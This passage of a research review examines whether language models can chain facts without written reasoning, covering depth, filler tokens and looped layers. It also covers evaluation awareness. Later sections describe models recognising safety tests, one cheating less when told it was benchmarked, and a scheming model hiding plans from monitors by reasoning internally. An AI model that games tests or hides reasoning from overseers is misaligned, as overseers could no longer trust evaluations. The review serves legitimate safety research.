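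Some of this recall may come from shortcuts. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 59% of Liu and colleagues' two-hop questions, 41% of the three-hop ones and 41% of the four-hop ones, counting only questions whose single facts it knew. Even Gemini 3 Pro scored near chance on Greenblatt's four-hop questions. Llama 3 8B is much smaller and unlikely to be better at chaining, so the first and last items in Liu and colleagues' questions probably often appear together in ordinary text. Such associations would help much less in getting from Tesla to radon, and the depth argument still applies to chains like that.

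### More layers, with the rules in the prompt

The clearest test of depth comes from *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026), which trained small networks on logic puzzles. Each prompt states some facts and some rules, such as "if A and B are true, then C is true", and asks whether a conclusion follows. Because the prompt contains all the rules, the experiment shows how depth affects reasoning but doesn't test recall of facts from training.

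The researchers made some networks deeper and gave others more attention heads, the parts of a layer that gather information from other words. More heads let a layer gather more kinds of information at once. The table shows accuracy on puzzles that have up to six steps and are built differently from those in training.

| Network | Immediate answer | Written steps |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, 4 heads | 85.7% | 97.4% |
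| 8 layers, 16 heads | 90.6% | 96.6% |
| 16 layers, 4 heads | 96.6% | 98.7% |
| 48 layers, 4 heads | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Adding layers closed the gap between immediate answers and written reasoning, while adding heads only narrowed it. But written reasoning still helped on puzzles of seven to twelve steps, which were longer than any in training. On these, the 48-layer network scored 76% when it answered immediately and 94% when it wrote out its steps. With 128 layers, the gap was still five points.

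The benefit of extra layers also depended on training. All the networks in the table had learned both to write out the steps and to answer immediately. When Vompa and Tammet left the written steps out of the training, networks with 16 and 32 layers did no better than one with eight.

Their results also show why it is hard to say how many steps a layer is worth. Suppose A is true, and the rules say that A implies B, B implies C, C implies D and D implies E. Applying one rule per layer takes four layers to reach E. But a network could first combine neighbouring rules into "A implies C" and "C implies E", and then combine those into "A implies E", which takes two. For a chain of $\delta$ steps, the two methods need about

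$$\delta \quad\text{and}\quad \lceil \log_2 \delta \rceil$$

layers. An eight-layer network seemed to use something like the faster method when each rule had one condition, and the slower one when each had three.

So the steps of a chain don't always have to happen in order. The faster method is probably much harder with remembered facts, because the network would have to recall who Lennon married before any earlier step had identified Lennon. Neither method explains why a network needed as many as 48 layers to match written reasoning on six-step puzzles, and Vompa and Tammet leave this open.

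### What filler tokens add

Filler tokens let a network do more work in parallel, but they don't increase the number of steps it can do in sequence. Each filler token passes through all the layers and can use information from earlier tokens. But at any layer it can use only what the layers below have computed, so every path from the question to the answer still passes through each layer at most once. With more tokens, the network can look up several facts at once, or work on the same fact at several tokens.

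Older models such as GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) warned against assuming the same of larger models, and newer models do benefit. Greenblatt checked whether Claude Opus 4.5 was just responding to the description of the filler in its prompt. It scored the same on his mathematics problems whether the prompt described the filler numbers as extra space to think or as distractors.

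*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, July 2026) showed what happens at the filler tokens in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In one task, the models had to add the atomic numbers of two elements. The first number was readable at the early filler tokens and the second at later ones, and the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 got the sum wrong, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was not, which means the model had usually recalled the facts but failed to add them.

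The models also use what they store at the filler tokens. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, such as the ages at which two people died. They then replaced DeepSeek V3's stored state at the filler tokens of one question with the state from the second. The second question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next words, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

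The most relevant test for depth used a series of equations in which each value depends on the one before. Filler tokens raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%. With filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same order across the layers as without it, but were spread over more tokens. When the model wrote out its working instead, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The depth argument predicts this difference, although the comparison comes from average patterns on a single task. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which makes sense because those tokens can't use words that come after them.

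Filler adds no layers, so a model must already be deep enough for the questions it gets right only with filler. The same is true of part of Gemini 3 Pro's improvement on two-hop questions, where the model had enough layers but lacked the room, or enough attempts, to complete the chains reliably.

### Networks that reuse their layers

A looped transformer that runs its whole stack of layers *k* times before producing a token raises the limit on sequential steps by a factor of *k*. It can also reuse facts from its lower layers, as Zhang and colleagues' looped network did.

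Vompa and Tammet compared a network of eight separate layers with one that used a single layer eight times, so both had the same depth. On puzzles of up to six steps, the network with the reused layer scored 95.9% and the one with separate layers scored 89.1%. Reuse probably helps here because every step of a deduction is the same kind of operation. On longer puzzles, both networks scored 63.4%. Reuse gave little advantage on the shorter puzzles when the layers lacked their feed-forward part, which processes each word separately.

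A model that loops through its layers normally still has a limit on how many steps it can chain, but one way of saving memory could remove that limit. Models keep intermediate results from earlier tokens in a store called the KV cache. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument* (2026) considers a model that makes up to ten passes per token but has room in the cache for the results of only five. The sixth pass overwrites the results of the first, so the next token can read those later results during its own first pass and continue from there. The possible sequence of steps then grows with every token, and the model could carry out a long chain of reasoning while processing meaningless filler tokens.

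### Measuring opaque serial depth

Counting layers is a crude way to compare such designs, partly because researchers don't agree on what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose measuring opaque serial depth, the longest sequence of basic operations a model can perform without passing through something people can read. Each operation combines at most two numbers, but several operations can happen at the same time, so adding eight numbers takes three rounds.

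They calculated upper limits of 4,490 for Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters but only about 2.6 times the depth. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximation for an ordinary transformer that shows why:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\big)$$

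Here *d* is the length of the vectors that pass between layers and *S* is the number of tokens in the text. With 80 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. Doubling the length of the vectors adds less than 5%, and doubling the length of the text, whether with filler or other content, adds about 1%.

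Developers have mostly made models bigger without making them much deeper. Sheffield and colleagues found little growth in depth among open models in recent years, with Kimi K3 as a recent exception. A model that passed its internal vectors back to itself for 1,000 steps, instead of writing words, would have 1,000 times the depth of a single forward pass.

The calculated depth can depend heavily on which intermediate outputs count as readable. DiffusionGemma drafts many words at once and revises them over several steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if people can interpret the intermediate drafts, and roughly 48 times in the worst case if they can't. To try to settle such cases, Sheffield and colleagues count an intermediate output as readable if the model learned to produce it by imitating human text or other media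 that people understand. Researchers can then calculate depth before training, but a chain of thought counts as readable even if later training turns it into gibberish.

GPT-6 Astra reportedly loops, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's previous best models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. That might be enough for a model to go from two or three hops to four or five. But depth only limits what a network could learn to do, and Vompa and Tammet's deeper networks gained nothing from their extra layers until they had the right training.

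## What do instruction tuning and reasoning training change?

Training after pretraining mostly helps a model use what it has already learned. The gains are largest when the model can write out its steps, which turns an out-of-context problem into an in-context one. Reinforcement learning can also make a model better at recalling single facts without writing anything first. It is still unclear whether reasoning training improves or weakens a model's ability to chain facts without written steps, because the published experiments don't properly compare this ability before and after the training.

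Instruction tuning turns a base model into an assistant by training it on good answers and on people's preferences between answers. Reasoning training then uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for correct answers it gives after a long chain of thought.

### Three ways for a score to rise

A model might do better on two-hop questions after instruction tuning or reasoning training for several reasons. The training may have given the network a new ability to do a second lookup. It may have made an existing ability easier to elicit with an ordinary prompt. Or the model may have started writing down the bridge entity before it answers.

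Testing the model in several formats can help tell these apart, as in this invented example.

| | Immediate answer, ordinary prompt | Immediate answer, best prompt | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 10% | 30% | 80% |
| After, with a new ability | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| After, with easier elicitation | 30% | 30% | 80% |
| After, with more writing | 10% | 30% | 80% |

The last row is the same as the first. But if the model used to answer immediately and now writes out its steps by default, a user who doesn't specify a format will see accuracy rise from 10% to 80%. The test for elicitation is imperfect because an experimenter can never be sure they have found the best prompt.

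### What written steps do

A model that cannot immediately say which band first played at the Boardwalk club may still find the answer by listing bands in writing and recalling where each one started. Asked who hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, it can write "1984" and then recall that year's host. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that models tend to use information in the prompt more reliably than information from fine-tuning.

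Yang, Kassner and colleagues built a set of shortcut-free questions, most of which have a year as the bridge entity. When GPT-4o wrote out its steps on these questions, it combined 92.8% of the pairs of facts it knew, compared with 7.6% when it didn't. The model was the same in both tests, so the 85-point difference comes from writing out the steps.

Instruction-tuned models tend to write out intermediate steps even when not asked to, so Yang, Kassner and colleagues told the models to fill in a blank with only the answer, and excluded correct answers that came after the bridge entity. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think step by step "only internally" and to use the person's year of birth did not help. It scored 6.1%, compared with 8.4% under the usual instruction.

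Even a couple of words before the answer can supply a reasoning step. In a follow-up to the 2023 chatbot experiments, models often wrote something like "calling code" before giving a country's telephone code. Counting only answers without such words lowered the average score from 34% to 17%. Worked examples in the prompt brought it back to about 34%, so the models could probably do the tasks without the extra words but needed the prompt to show which format was wanted.

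Reasoning training makes models more systematic when they search their knowledge in writing. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, asked models what medical code 57.95 stands for, which is the replacement of a urinary catheter. An instruction-tuned model guessed wrongly, while a reasoning model found the answer by going from the chapter to the range 57.0–57.99 and then to the procedure. On a multiple-choice test of such codes, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, beat the instruction-tuned DeepSeek-V3 by 24 points. Prompting both models to go through the hierarchy first shrank the gap to 7.5 points, so DeepSeek-V3 had learned many of the codes it had failed to recall.

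Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most of the gains since GPT-4 on other tasks to written reasoning. The length of software task that models can complete with a chain of thought has doubled every 182 days. The length of task they can complete without one has taken about twice as long to double, though the two measurements use different tasks.

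### Base models and their tuned versions

Some ability to chain facts exists before instruction tuning. Yang, Kassner and colleagues tested 557 checkpoints of OLMo 7B, whose pretraining text is public. They found 110 two-hop questions for which the model knew both facts at some point and was unlikely to be guessing. The model answered 13 of them correctly at one or more checkpoints, although the first and last items in the chain never appeared together in any training sequence. In 12 of the 13 cases, it learned both facts first. This is good evidence that pretraining alone can produce chaining, but a correct answer at one checkpoint doesn't show that the model can chain facts reliably.

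Few studies directly compare base and tuned models. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues tested four versions of Qwen2.5-32B on the medical codes. The distilled version was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers, including its written reasoning.

| Version | Asked for only the answer | Asked to explain | Asked to go through the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 22.1% | 33.2% | 40.4% |
| Instruction-tuned | 37.9% | 47.5% | 46.9% |
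| Distilled | 37.5% | 38.0% | 44.7% |
| Reasoning | 48.2% | 51.3% | 50.5% |

Instruction tuning raised the score for immediate answers by 16 points from the base model's 22.1%. But the base model scored 40.4%, more than the instruction-tuned model's immediate answers, when the prompt told it to go through the hierarchy, so it evidently knew more than its immediate answers showed. Some of the 16 points may also come from a better grasp of how to answer a multiple-choice question. Reasoning models go through the hierarchy in writing even when the prompt asks for only an answer, so the reasoning model's 48.2% does not measure unwritten recall.

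These questions test single facts. There is less evidence on conclusions that require combining several facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues tested base and tuned versions of several models but did not analyse the differences between them. Balesni and colleagues taught their invented facts about Russ and Hay only to instruction-tuned models, so their experiment cannot show whether instruction tuning contributes to the two-hop curse.

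The follow-up to the chatbot experiments comes closer to comparing a chat model with a base model. When only answers without extra words counted, GPT-3.5 scored about 13%, compared with 17% for an OpenAI base model. But the models differ, and GPT-3.5 had to learn the descriptions from conversation replies instead of plain documents. The experimenter thought a better set-up might have raised its score a lot.

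The two DeepSeek models trained on insecure code offer a cleaner comparison. The assistant shifted further than the base model, which suggests that instruction tuning can make a model generalise more broadly, but isn't evidence that it helps the model chain facts.

### Better recall of single facts

Models store many facts that they cannot recall when asked. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as stored if a model can supply it after reading the part of the Wikipedia article that leads up to it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested, but without written reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them.

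Increasing a model's size seems to help it store facts more than it helps it recall them. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, the share of facts that were not stored fell from 85% to 23%, while failures to recall stored facts became more common. Part of that increase was to be expected, because a model can only fail to recall facts it has stored, and the 1-billion-parameter model had stored only 15% of them.

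Reinforcement learning can improve recall even when the model writes no reasoning steps. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained instruction-tuned models to answer factual questions immediately, rewarding only correct answers. They removed test questions about any fact that also appeared in training. The table shows accuracy on one set of questions for four sizes of Qwen2.5.

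| Parameters | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 21.4% | 34.1% | 12.7 |
| 14 billion | 25.2% | 41.9% | 16.6 |
| 32 billion | 27.9% | 42.1% | 14.1 |
| 72 billion | 34.6% | 49.6% | 15.0 |

This training helped the smallest model about as much as a tenfold increase in size would have. The gain was no smaller in larger models, so a large model doesn't automatically make full use of the information it has stored. Accuracy hardly changed on a harder set of questions, where the models rarely produced a correct answer for the training to reward.

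A few points of the gain may come from answers that were easier to grade. In a check of 200 answers against human judgements, the automatic grader never accepted a wrong answer, but it wrongly rejected 11% of answers before training and 5% afterwards.

To see whether the training had taught the models new facts, Yang, Zang and colleagues let them answer each question many times. If one attempt has probability $p$ of being right, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts is right is

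$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The trained models did about as well in one or two attempts as the original models did in 16 or 32. With 256 attempts, most of the difference disappeared. The training had mainly raised the probability of answers the models could already produce, rather than adding new knowledge. Repeated attempts can also bring out these answers, since an answer with a probability of 5% has an 81% chance of appearing at least once in 32 attempts.

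This test would be much less useful for Greenblatt's two-hop questions about chemical elements, because random guessing among the 118 elements would produce the right answer at least once in 256 attempts about 89% of the time.

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues also found that the benefit extends to facts that weren't in the training data. They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on rare facts, then tested it on common facts of different kinds that it had failed to recall in three attempts. Afterwards, it recalled 10.1% of them. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same rare facts gave only 1%, so lucky guesses can't explain the result. Most of the benefit came from repeatedly generating new answers and training on the correct ones. A larger, 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved slightly less, to 7.1%.

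None of these experiments tested whether better recall also improves chaining.

### What happens without the chain of thought?

Reasoning training could weaken a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps, because a model that can always write them out has less need to chain facts internally. It could also strengthen that ability by reinforcing changes in the network that help the model recall useful facts.

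*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) forced reasoning models to leave their reasoning empty, which made their recall of facts 6.9% worse on average. The models clearly benefit from writing out their reasoning before they answer, but this doesn't show that reasoning training made their immediate answers worse. Recall may also have dropped because the models weren't used to empty reasoning.

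Gekhman and colleagues separated the effect of the words in Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning from the effect of extra computation by replacing the reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. The table shows accuracy on a single attempt for two sets of questions, mostly about single facts.

| | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated sentence | 26.2% | 55.4% |
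| Model's own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The repeated sentence provided most of the gain. Writing it only once helped less, so switching the model into its reasoning mode does not explain the whole benefit. However, the model's own reasoning had a clearer advantage when the model could make many attempts. One reason is that reasoning produces related facts, which help the model find the answer. Without reasoning, Gemini named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal. It named the right one, still without reasoning, when the prompt listed facts about the other kings from its earlier reasoning.

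Reasoning training may also be why newer models can use filler tokens. If so, it would strengthen unwritten reasoning. Testing this would require comparing how well the same model uses filler tokens before and after reasoning training.

Some evidence suggests that reasoning training doesn't make models depend on writing out their reasoning. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer questions on common sense, logic and science before and after writing out their reasoning. Instruction-tuned models changed their answers in 25% of cases and reasoning models in 24%, but distilled models did so in 65%. Imitating another model's reasoning may therefore create more dependence on writing than reinforcement learning does. The 24% doesn't show that reasoning models' immediate answers are good, though, because a model can also give the same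 wrong answer both times.

Claude Opus 4.5 scores lower than Opus 4 on two-hop questions, which may be because more reasoning training weakens a model's ability to reason without writing out the steps. But Opus 4.5 may also be a smaller model, and Opus 4 could already reason at length before answering, so this isn't a comparison between models with and without reasoning training. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, which are also reasoning models, chain facts much better than older models do. If reasoning training does weaken this ability, other improvements have more than made up for it in these two models.

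There is also a limit to what any later training can add. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) measures how much a model $\pi$ relies on its chain of thought by replacing the chain and calculating the loss in accuracy:

$$\Delta_\Phi(\pi)=\text{succ}(\pi)-\text{succ}(\pi^\Phi)$$

Here $\text{succ}(\pi)$ is the model's accuracy with its own chain, and $\text{succ}(\pi^\Phi)$ is its accuracy after the replacement $\Phi$. For Gemini's recall of facts, replacing its reasoning with the repeated sentence lowers accuracy by less than 2 points. The paper proves that for certain tasks that need a long sequence of steps, a replacement that ignores the content of the chain always reduces accuracy to what a few passes through the network can achieve, however the model is trained. Two-hop questions need far fewer steps, so the theorem does not rule out improvement there. Shi's fine-tuning method, for example, improved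 chaining without adding any layers.

Researchers could test how reasoning training affects unwritten chaining by taking base models of several sizes and making three versions of each. One would have only instruction tuning, another would also have reasoning training, and the last would instead have reinforcement learning on immediate answers. All versions would answer the same two-hop questions immediately, with and without filler tokens, and the questions would rely only on facts that every version can recall. Teaching each version the facts about Russ and Hay would also show whether either kind of reinforcement learning helps a model overcome the two-hop curse.

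## Do larger models make better use of what they know about themselves and their tests?

Newer models are better than older ones at telling a test from ordinary use, but size alone has a weak and inconsistent effect. It is unclear how much of this skill is out-of-context reasoning. Most tests contain clues in their format or wording, so a model can often recognise one without recalling anything it has read about that test.

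### Situational awareness

Berglund and colleagues split situational awareness into three parts. A situationally aware model understands in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like itself. It can recognise which of these stages it is in. It also has self-locating knowledge, meaning it knows that the facts apply to itself.

They explain self-locating knowledge with a story in which Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medication. He knows this but won't look for the medication until he realizes he may be Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model could know a lot about how companies test chatbots and never apply it to its own answers.

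The worry behind the chatbot experiments was that a model could use out-of-context reasoning to exploit a safety test. In the worrying situation, a developer gives a model a test for the first time. The model's training text included a paper about the test, but the prompt doesn't mention the paper. To exploit what it has read, the model must work out from the questions which test this is, recall the paper and adjust its answer. Recalling the paper would be much easier if the prompt announced an alignment test with examples from a named paper. The chatbot experiments were a harmless version of the harder case, where the prompt doesn't mention the paper.

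Berglund and colleagues thought base models like GPT-3 had weak situational awareness at best, and they were unsure which stage of training would produce more of it. Pretraining teaches a model facts about how models are built and tested, but it rewards the model for predicting human text, not for describing itself accurately. Later training does reward that accuracy, though it may not teach the model many new facts.

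### The Situational Awareness Dataset

Laine, Chughtai and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset in 2024. It tests what models know about themselves, what they can infer about their situation and whether they act on it. The dataset has seven task categories and over 13,000 questions, according to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025).

All 16 models in the original tests scored above chance. Claude 3 Opus scored highest but was far below the human baseline on some tasks. General knowledge only partly predicted the scores. Chat models did better than their base models on these tests but not on tests of general knowledge, so instruction tuning seems to help a model apply its knowledge to itself.

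Later researchers have mostly used one part of the dataset, in which the model has to identify whether a short text comes from an evaluation or from ordinary use. This part contains 400 texts, half of each kind. One is a request for a lecture on the Critical Path Method, a technique for planning projects.

### A power law with exceptions

Researchers can also look for signs of recognition inside a model. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, did this for 15 models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters. They used 203 pairs of prompts that contrasted a test with ordinary use. At each layer $\ell$, they subtracted the model's average vector for ordinary use from its average vector for tests and scaled the result to length 1. This gave them a direction, $v_\ell$. They then scored each of the 400 texts by how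 far the vectors $a_\ell^i$ for its $T$ tokens pointed in that direction:

$$s_\ell(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_\ell^i(x)\cdot v_\ell$$

A common way to judge such scores is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen text of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Chaudhary and colleagues took the best layer in each model and found that its distance from 0.5 grew with the number of parameters $N$, roughly as a power law:

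$$|\text{AUROC}-0.5|\approx aN^{b}$$

They show this as a smoothed line through the points and give no values for $a$ and $b$. The curve has to flatten eventually, because the distance can't exceed 0.5. If the distance were 0.2 at 7 billion parameters and 0.3 at 70 billion (invented figures), the curve would reach 0.5 at about 1.3 trillion.

The data has more serious problems. GPT-OSS contributed only one size and Llama only two, so much of the trend comes from comparing different families. Picking the best layer after seeing the scores also favours models with more layers, because they get more chances at a high score. The researchers left out the Qwen models, whose scores did not rise with size, because they suspected benchmark material had leaked into Qwen's training. Gemma 3 27B did not fit the pattern either, but they kept it in.

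Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested Qwen on the same 400 texts and found no sign that it had memorised them. The table shows the AUROC of the best layer and the model's accuracy when asked directly which kind of text it was reading.

| Model | Parameters | AUROC, best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
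| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.586 | 50.7% |

Neither family follows a power law. With 400 texts, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about five points, so the differences among the three largest Qwen models could be noise. Gemma's fall of 26 points is far too large to be noise. The largest Gemma presumably stores more information about AI testing than the smallest, yet it did no better than guessing. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen had the strongest internal signal in its family but the lowest accuracy, so a model can represent the difference between the two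 kinds of text without using it to answer.

A larger comparison did find a weak trend with size. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 37 open models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters judge whether chat transcripts came from evaluations. AUROC rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Instruction tuning raised it by 0.05 to 0.17, so for some models it helped more than making the model a hundred times larger would. Turning on a reasoning mode did not reliably improve the score. The best model, with 14 billion parameters, reached 0.714, while people score 0.819.

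Some of the ability comes from pretraining. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) separated benchmark questions from real users' messages by looking inside the base versions of Olmo 3. The first stage of instruction tuning made the separation clearer, and later stages changed it little. This partly answers the question Berglund and colleagues left open, but telling a maths problem from a casual message is a much simpler skill than the one they had in mind.

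### Newer commercial models

Commercial models show a clearer improvement from one generation to the next. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a set of 746 transcripts and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a live product. In every closed model family, the newest model scored highest.

| Company | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
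|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |

These are AUROC values, so Claude Opus 4.6, the newest Anthropic model tested, would rank a random evaluation above a random piece of ordinary use 89% of the time. The oldest Anthropic model tested, Claude Haiku 4.5, belongs to the company's line of smaller models, so the models in the first row differ in both size and release date.

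Small choices in the method can change scores as much as the differences between some models do. Li and colleagues picked the best questions for each model separately, because using one set for all models lowered some scores by up to 0.08. The scores also depended on which model had written the ordinary transcripts, since every model tested rated Claude's as more natural than the others'. The method also assumes that a model answers honestly when asked if something is a test, and nobody has checked this assumption.

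Recognising a test when asked is different from noticing one unprompted. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. Anthropic found that its later Claude Sonnet 5 did so significantly more often than earlier models.

A model's written output is a poor guide to what it has recognised, though. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, found that 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned, in a statement quoted by Forkast, that the newer model might be less aware of the test or might only be showing it less. Six open models in Heidari and colleagues' experiments almost never mentioned a test, although all of them represented the difference internally.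 Size had no consistent effect on how often the models showed awareness either. Signs of it appeared in about 3% of answers from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo and 6% from the 32-billion one, but in about 5% from both the 8-billion and 32-billion Qwen3 models.

Anthropic now also examines its models' internals. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the results.

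| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The 43% can't be read as a rise from Sonnet 4.5's 13%, because the 13% counted only suspicions that the model put into words. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Without one, it is hard to say how far the 43% should lower confidence in the audit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns readers to consider evaluation awareness before taking an absence of failures as proof of reliability.

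### Clues in the prompt and facts from memory

Few of these results show whether a model remembered anything about a particular test. A model might recognise a test in several ways, which rely on memory to very different degrees.

| What the prompt contains | What the model has to recall |
|---|---|
| A statement that this is a benchmark | What benchmarks are for |
| Multiple-choice options, a tool for submitting answers or oddly formal language | That tests often look like this |
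| An ordinary-looking question from a published test | That this test exists and how it works |

The first row is close to reasoning in context, because the prompt supplies the key fact. In the second, the model relies on a general impression of what tests look like. The last row is the case that concerned Berglund and colleagues.

Claude Fable 5.2 is a good example of the first. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task on which it tended to cheat, then added a line at the top of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The newer model made far more use of the same clue, but it did not have to work out for itself that it was in a test. peralice tried only one such change and calls the findings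 very tentative.

Much of the open models' skill seems to belong in the second row. Nayan and colleagues tested 32 of them on prompts that paired each format, benchmark or casual, with each purpose, evaluation or ordinary use, so format alone couldn't help a model identify the purpose. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, and the best model scored only 0.622. On the texts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, neutral rewording significantly lowered accuracy in 13 of 36 models.

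Recognising a test and acting on it are also separate abilities. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models said they were in a test but behaved much as they otherwise would. In Nayan and colleagues' experiments, only one of 15 pairs of measures was significantly related. The models best at spotting evaluations changed their answers least when a harmful request was reframed, for example as a hypothetical situation.

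To isolate what the last row describes, researchers could train models of several sizes on documents about an invented safety test whose questions look like everyday requests. They could then compare how the models behave on those questions and on similar requests that no document describes. A difference that grew with model size would be the evidence Berglund and colleagues were looking for.

### Do trivia chains bear on this?

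Linking Tesla's age at death to radon seems very different from recognising a safety test. Greenblatt has conceded to critics that the facts a scheming model needs would be more closely associated, but he thinks its prompt will lack relevant information during its best opportunities to sabotage work or escape. He also admits that it is unclear what chaining unrelated facts would correspond to in a scheming model.

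The MASK benchmark suggests that the critics are largely right about recognising tests. It measures honesty by putting a model under pressure to contradict something it believes. To exploit it, a model would have to connect the odd pressure in the question with MASK, and MASK with the way it is scored. Any paper about MASK is likely to describe both the pressure and the scoring, so the model may have learned to go straight from one to the other. Models combine facts much more easily when they have learned them from the same document. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma's 77% also supports the critics, since a model that small is very unlikely to be good at chaining trivia. Poor scores on Greenblatt's questions are therefore no reason to think that a model can't recognise a test.

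They may still be evidence of the general weakness within a forward pass that he suspects, which would matter more for planning than for recognition. To deceive a particular company's monitoring system, a model might have to combine facts about the monitor, the task and its own abilities that no document had put together. If it couldn't do this internally, it would have to write out the steps in its chain of thought, where people could read them. But GPT-6 Astra's success with four and five steps suggests that the weakness is already shrinking.

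Balesni and colleagues recommend testing whole harmful tasks under monitoring. This would avoid having to decide how much trivia matters, because a staged task would include whatever mix of familiar and unfamiliar facts the job requires. However, the model may recognise that the task is staged. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment. The model had said so often that it was in a test that the evaluator no longer considered the results reliable.

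## How far can these trends be extrapolated?

These trends support only rough forecasts. Accuracy on two-hop questions about real facts rose quickly between 2023 and 2025, and a simple projection puts it at 90% by late 2027, but choosing different models or questions shifts that date by years. Scores on short chains are poor predictors of scores on long ones, and accuracy on reversed facts shows no upward trend to extrapolate.

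### A forecast that failed

In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought, and he chose two questions to test this. The easier one asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. The harder one asks which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube.

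Gao posted the easier question on Manifold Markets, where people bet play money on future events, under the title *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought*. The deadline was 2026. The model had to be recognisably a transformer and answer immediately, and nobody could train it on similar combinations or put examples of them in its prompt. At one point, traders gave this a 49% chance.

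Early results were mixed. One trader reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently gave an answer that was one too high. Another found that Google's Gemini answered correctly and could also do the same kind of sum with gold and Einstein. Gao responded with two facts that were no harder, and Gemini failed completely. He wanted to know whether models could combine simple facts in general, so he counted easily found failures as evidence that they couldn't.

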